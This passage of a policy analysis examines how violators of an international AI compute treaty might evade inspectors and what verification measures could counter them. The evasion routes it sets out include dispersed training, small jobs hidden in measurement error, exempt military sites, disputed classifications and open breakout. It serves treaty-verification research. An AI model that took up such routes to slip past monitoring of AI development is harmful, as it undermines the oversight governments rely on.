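Slow connections make dispersal expensive. In the simulator, cutting every site from 100 Mbps to 10 Mbps raises the cost of a 10^25 run about 90-fold. Rahman still rejects speed caps because they would have to apply to everyone's internet service and a government could exempt its own sites. Monitoring traffic looks no more promising, because most of it is encrypted and a site would need no more capacity than many homes have. Barnett is slightly more hopeful that internet providers could spot suspicious patterns, but grants that a competent violator might evade detection. Lowering the 16-chip limit is another option, but it would require more intrusive checks on ordinary owners.

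### More people and more purchases

Splitting a cluster weakens its physical signals, but someone still has to buy the chips, rent the space, and install and repair the machines. A single hidden site can have a small, closely guarded staff, while a network needs technicians who visit many places. Rahman expects the number of potential informants to grow with the number of sites.

Suppose each site has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of attracting an investigation, and one investigation in ten exposes the whole network. A network of 30 sites then has a 7% chance of exposure over two years. Rahman expects the memory limit to multiply the number of sites by five, which would raise the chance to 30%. That is above the 23.3% at which hiding stopped being worthwhile in the invented payoff example, so the limit could deter a violator even though it adds little to the cost. A network of 5,000 sites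 has a 39% chance of exposure in the first month and a 95% chance within six months.

The two rates are invented, but they illustrate how the problem changes with the size of the network. A run at 10^24 FLOP needs only a handful of sites, so human sources are not much more likely to find it than if it were in a single building. A run at 10^26 FLOP would need several thousand sites, and keeping them secret would probably be harder than paying for them.

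Rahman models whistleblower rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Such programs could start at once because they need no new hardware. But a US reward is of limited use to a technician who works for a foreign government and can't safely leave the country.

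Forensic accounting has a similar weakness. Banks and tax authorities look for people who break a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run in the same way. Rahman expects auditors to notice if a private company in a market economy spends hundreds of millions of dollars on undisclosed hardware. But a government can pay from a secret budget, so investigators would have to rely more on the sellers' records than on the buyer's.

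Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence that leads to the others. They would have to act at all of them at nearly the same time, because a network can survive the loss of a few sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a way to keep training when chips break. Groups of chips train separately, and the system merges whatever updates arrive in time. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a single group spent 40% of its time on useful work, while 16 separate groups spent 86%. An inspector's seizure would affect such a run much as a breakdown does. The detection probability p for a dispersed cluster should therefore count only discoveries that expose enough of the network to stop it.

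### How far the estimates reach

Rahman took the main penalties from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. The simulator extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Splitting each copy between sites adds uncertainty. Under cautious assumptions about eight-way splits, a 2,000-site network has 49% less quality-adjusted compute than in the best guess.

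The three headline cost estimates are therefore not equally reliable. A run at 10^24 FLOP would be only twice the size of Covenant-72B and would use few copies, so the $1.6 million estimate hardly depends on extrapolation. A run at 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B, and the $3.8 billion estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rahman considers it a robust finding that dispersed training can exceed the limits in existing laws and proposals, but calls the precise values above 10^26 substantially uncertain.

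Several researchers doubt that dispersed training can produce a frontier model. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, called it almost impossible to train one on a network of ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, argued in the same article that few organizations could afford enough chips and that governments could trace their purchases. At the time, dispersed training had produced a model with 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B has since weakened Erdil's technical objection, but Heim and Pilz's argument about chip purchases still holds.

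Epoch AI's later review found that the technical obstacles could be overcome and that the real constraint was the supply of chips. The largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. That forecast is about startups and volunteers pooling spare chips. A government would buy or divert its own chips, and its main obstacle would be the treaty's chip tracking.

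Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. They point out that it changes how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement themselves. These points matter more under Plan A, where legal development continues, than under the MIRI draft, because even a slow and inefficient network can exceed the draft's limit. Ansari is the most pessimistic about the trend, warning that if dispersed training keeps scaling, inspectors' ability to detect frontier training by its physical signs could erode within a decade.

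Most of this debate concerns training a model from scratch, which requires the most communication between sites. Reinforcement learning requires far less, and sites can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether dispersal was the cause. If the method works, a violator that began with a stolen or public model could skip training from scratch, the stage at which Rahman's penalties are largest.

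## When misusing declared compute stays the cheapest path

A hidden cluster, at one site or many, needs chips that inspectors don't know about, and its owner must keep it secret for months or years. A violator that already runs a declared site can avoid both problems by using the chips it has. In the invented example, misusing declared compute stays the better choice until inspectors have a 24% chance of catching it in time. In several situations, the chance of detection may stay below that level, or the violator may have another reason not to build a hidden cluster.

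### While monitoring is new or incomplete

If a treaty took effect before its monitoring worked, the detection probability p would be low at declared sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special-purpose hardware in data centers and building a facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks.

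Suppose p in the invented example rises steadily from zero to 0.9 over those five years. Misuse is then better for a violator than hiding for the first 16 months, and p doesn't reach the level that deters misuse altogether until month 22. A violator who expects this rise has a reason to cheat early.

The MIRI draft allows 120 days for registering clusters, and inspectors would not be at every site during that time. At realistic speeds, 100,000 H100s could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP in those 120 days. Scher and colleagues consider staggered deadlines, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on. In 10 days, a 100,000-chip site could complete only a third of a 10^26 FLOP run, but that is still 34 times the draft's limit. Staggering might also give governments more opportunities to hide chips.

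Switching chips off would remove the advantage of misusing them, and it doesn't require better tools. The draft requires operators to power down any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. This stops every service the chips provide, and Barnett treats it as a last resort. The shutdown could also last years, since Scher and colleagues think suitable security features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, plus one or two years to retrofit existing chips.

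### Violations that need little computing

Some violations use so little computing that they fall within the inspectors' measurement error. This keeps p low, and the cost c is close to zero because the chips are already running.

Modifying an existing model is an example. A declared site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap on such training, in about seven hours, or 1% of the site's monthly computation. If inspectors can estimate the monthly total only to within 5%, five such jobs would fit inside the margin of error. Even 5% may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their rated speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. They also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

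Small jobs are also easy to hide, so using declared compute for them offers only a slight advantage. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, and someone could break the training rules on that hardware without using a declared site.

More detailed monitoring would raise p. Baker and colleagues examine six approaches and think two might extend to small-scale use of frontier models: security features inside chips, and devices that record data passing between chips. Whistleblowers and interviews are less promising because few people need to know about a small job.

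Governments could instead lower the benefit B. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes a catastrophe, and he argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such models. If none existed, a violator would gain much less from a small undetected job. If one existed, governments would have to control the chips that run models as well as those that train them, including clusters of only a few chips.

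### Disputes over what the rules allow

A violator may not need to hide its work if it can argue that the work is legal. Baker and colleagues describe declarations that are honest but non-compliant, such as a company reporting that it has deployed an AI system and hoping nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. A government could go further and claim that the approval wasn't needed. Inspectors would almost certainly know about the work, but the penalty L might be close to zero because the parties couldn't agree that anyone had broken the rules.

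The MIRI draft leaves room for such arguments. It restricts research that advances general-purpose AI but encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and robotics. Its technical body may allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities it considers safe, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Developers might also learn a lot about general-purpose AI from building a large model for medical research, and the model's purpose would be hard to judge from the computing alone.

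Running existing models raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't being used for forbidden work, such as AI research. They believe the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for such use to matter much, but they expect monitoring to become harder the longer AI advances before a treaty.

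If work continues during a dispute, delay favors the violator. The draft gives a government five days to explain suspicious activity, and in that time 10,000 H100s could do 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a complete forbidden run requires. The draft also requires advance approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. For those runs, delay holds up the developer instead, even if the work is harmless. The technical body can also pause a run that shows worrying results.

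Numerical limits also leave less room for dispute. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Research is harder to define with a number. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body can change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council, so either could block approval and let a definition it opposed expire.

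### Military and other exempt sites

Barnett warns that governments that keep foreign inspectors out of military data centers may be just as unwilling to open classified research programs. This is a problem even if no such programs exist, because other governments need evidence that they don't.

The MIRI draft suggests a compromise for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies and militaries may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if governments saw them as unfair.

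An exemption lowers the detection probability p without raising the cost c. Other governments already know that the building exists and expect it to use a lot of power, so the violator doesn't have to pay to conceal it. They can watch the site from outside, but Harack and colleagues say that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state is computing without its cooperation. In the invented example, if the detection probability at an exempt site were 0.05, misuse there would be worth 83, compared with 25 for hiding. Better monitoring of ordinary declared sites would then move violations to exempt sites instead of hidden clusters.

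A limit on the size of the exemption would reduce B. If a government could exempt only 100 H100-equivalents in total, a 10^24 run on them would take almost ten months. With 10,000, it would take three days. Inspectors might be able to enforce a size limit from the perimeter. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but couldn't enter the factories. Scher and colleagues think similar checks at a data center, along with measurements of its power, heat and network traffic, would provide some clues about its work, but they doubt that perimeter checks alone could give reasonable assurance.

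Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring inside secret facilities. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty may have to regulate those uses. They still think data center rules could become verifiable if the equipment protects secrets. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work.

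### Projects too large to hide

Hiding more chips costs more and is more likely to be discovered. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that a hidden cluster could have at most a million chips, and they think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. A 10^28 FLOP training run would take about eight years on 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about nine months at a site the size of Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million. A government that wanted to finish such a run in a reasonable time would have to use declared chips.

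The displacement argument's third premise, that a hidden cluster is still worth building, is false in this case. Suppose chips and concealment raise the cost of hiding in the invented example from 30 to 80. Hiding then has a payoff of −25, so the violator will never choose it. Misusing declared compute remains worthwhile until the detection probability reaches 0.327, so every improvement in monitoring up to that point reduces the violator's best available payoff, and the violator gives up beyond it.

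Inspectors are also most likely to notice this kind of misuse, because it occupies a large part of a site for months. Tight monitoring may therefore deter very large projects completely, unless the government is willing to run them openly.

Better training methods could undo this. If they cut the compute needed for training threefold each year, a project that now needs all of Colossus 2 would fit on about 120,000 H100-equivalents after two years. That is still a large cluster to conceal, but another two years would bring it down to about 14,000. The result also depends on what the treaty allows, because under a strict treaty, a model trained with far less than 10^28 FLOP might surpass everyone else's.

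### Open seizure of declared chips

A government could expel the inspectors and train openly on its declared chips, much as North Korea used its declared nuclear fuel. Detection is then certain, so the violator's choice depends on L and on whether other governments can stop the project before it finishes. The government also pays the penalty whether or not it succeeds. The table compares breakout with hiding in the invented example, using different estimates of the penalty:

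| Penalty the violator expects | Value of hiding | Value of breakout if nobody stops it | Chance of being stopped that makes hiding better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | −102 | Hiding is always better |
| 50 | 47.5 | 48 | Above 0.5% |
| 20 | 52 | 78 | Above 26% |
| 0 | 55 | 98 | Above 43% |

Breakout is attractive only to a government that expects both a weak penalty and a slow or ineffective response, as a powerful country might.

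Nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would take, so the time available for a response is uncertain. A site like Colossus 2 needs about three days for 10^26 FLOP and 26 days for 10^27. Experiments and failed attempts could triple those times, while work done before the inspectors left would shorten them, as would using several such sites together.

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for investigating suspicions. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the government must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for other parties to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. If a government openly expelled inspectors, there would be little left to investigate, but the other parties would still have to agree on a response and carry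 it out.

Sanctions might take months to have much effect, which is probably too slow to stop a 10^27 run at a large site. Sabotage or a military strike could take days. The draft allows "protective actions" and cites the right of self-defense, but governments would hesitate to attack data centers in a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two countries with the most AI development, both have them.

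The location of the chips affects how quickly others can respond. The draft would keep chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor them all, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Scher and colleagues argue that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that data centers can probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby. Placing chips in another country would give stronger protection, because their owner couldn't seize them by expelling inspectors. But the host country could seize them, so neither rival would want the other to host them.

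Shutdown controls could work faster than any diplomatic response. The draft includes the possibility of chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring tool that can also enforce the rules, so that one government can't use it against a rival. But if the violator's approval were required, it could block the shutdown.

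Chips that stop working unless inspectors renew a license avoid this problem, because nobody has to vote to turn them off. The length of the license limits what a violator can do after expelling the inspectors. With 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a 30-day license allows about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a seven-day license 2.6 × 10^26, and a one-day license 3.8 × 10^25. Even the one-day figure is far above the MIRI draft's limit. The violator would also have the chips and could try to break the controls.

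Physical changes to the data centers would add more delay. Scher and colleagues note that slow cables between chips can restrict the chips to running existing models, so a government would have to rewire a site before training there. Destroying the chips and the factories would add a decade or more, but would mean losing present-day AI services.

Their draft is instead meant to keep the capacity for breakout from growing. The Executive Council could limit yearly chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest expansion. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need its unanimous approval, because otherwise a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. These limits would do little about the existing stock.

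### Malfunction or violation

Evidence of cheating at a declared site is usually less conclusive than the discovery of a hidden cluster. If a site's records don't match its power use, the operator can blame a technical fault. Under the MIRI draft, an unregistered cluster above the 16-chip limit is itself a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove that anyone trained a forbidden model on it.

This difference can make misuse the better choice for a violator even when inspectors notice it more often than hidden clusters are found. Suppose inspectors notice misuse in half of all cases but can prove it in only two-fifths of those, and the work continues in the rest. The effective probability of detection is then 20%, and misuse is worth 38 in the invented example. Hiding is worth 25, even with a 15% chance that the hidden cluster is found. At the same rate of proof, inspectors would have to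 notice misuse in 61% of cases for hiding to become the better choice.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or its staff more closely. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant recount its entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. If doubt remains, inspectors could ask for access to information the operator would normally keep secret. In extreme cases, they could demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation.

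A pause stops the work before anyone has proved a violation. If inspectors in the example stopped the forbidden job every time they noticed something wrong, misuse would be worth only 8, even if they got no better at proving violations. But pauses would be expensive for honest operators. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate Baker and colleagues use in one cost estimate, a week without 10,000 H100s would cost about $3.4 million, and a week without a million chips about $340 million.

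The parties could also impose partial penalties for unproven anomalies, so that a violator couldn't accumulate small gains without consequences. A guaranteed penalty of 60 for each unproven case would reduce the value of misuse in the example from 38 to 20. An honest government with a 5% chance of an accidental anomaly would expect to lose 3. Either a pause or a partial penalty would make hiding more valuable than misuse again, since hiding would still be worth 25.

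Some excuses would also become less believable with repetition. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one reporting up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, a site with 10,000 chips should have at most about one such error every five months, if each chip counts as one device. An operator who blamed one every week would be hard to believe. Software faults are more common and harder to rule out.

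Finding a hidden cluster can also leave it unclear who was responsible. A government could blame a company or say that it had only just discovered the site. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to settle such questions. A government can reasonably be expected to learn of violations on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report one would suggest that it was involved. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation, as it can under nuclear agreements.

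### Which path suits which violator

Violators differ in the chips they have, what they can keep secret and who can protect them. A national government can exempt its own sites, keep a budget secret and block an investigation. The MIRI draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council for challenge inspections, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, though the veto would look suspicious.

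A company has much less protection if its government wants to comply with the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that governments can make companies report their chips, examine sales records and question the technicians who build data centers. More people might also know about a hidden cluster than about misuse at a declared site. Baker and colleagues list researchers, managers and data center staff as potential witnesses to misuse at a declared site, and add construction workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff for a hidden cluster.

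A violator might also use declared and hidden compute together. The table below is an inference from these cases and the earlier cost and detection estimates. No published study has tested this inference.

| Violator | Likely cheapest path (inference) | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a large chip stock | Misuse at exempt or poorly monitored declared sites; once those are closed off, a hidden cluster of chips it never registered | It already has the chips and can limit inspectors' access | A credible threat of breakout, if it expects a weak penalty and a slow response |
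| State with few chips | A small hidden cluster, probably running or modifying an existing model | Inspectors can watch its few declared sites closely | Tight tracking of new chips, or a treaty under which small clusters bring little benefit |
| Company | Misuse of its own declared compute, through small jobs or disputed classifications | Its government can trace purchases and question staff | Advance approval of training runs, or a government that helps it hide |
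| Small group | Chips below the registration limit, or rented time at a declared site | It needs little computing and can't afford a large cluster | A lower registration limit, or closer checks on small customers |
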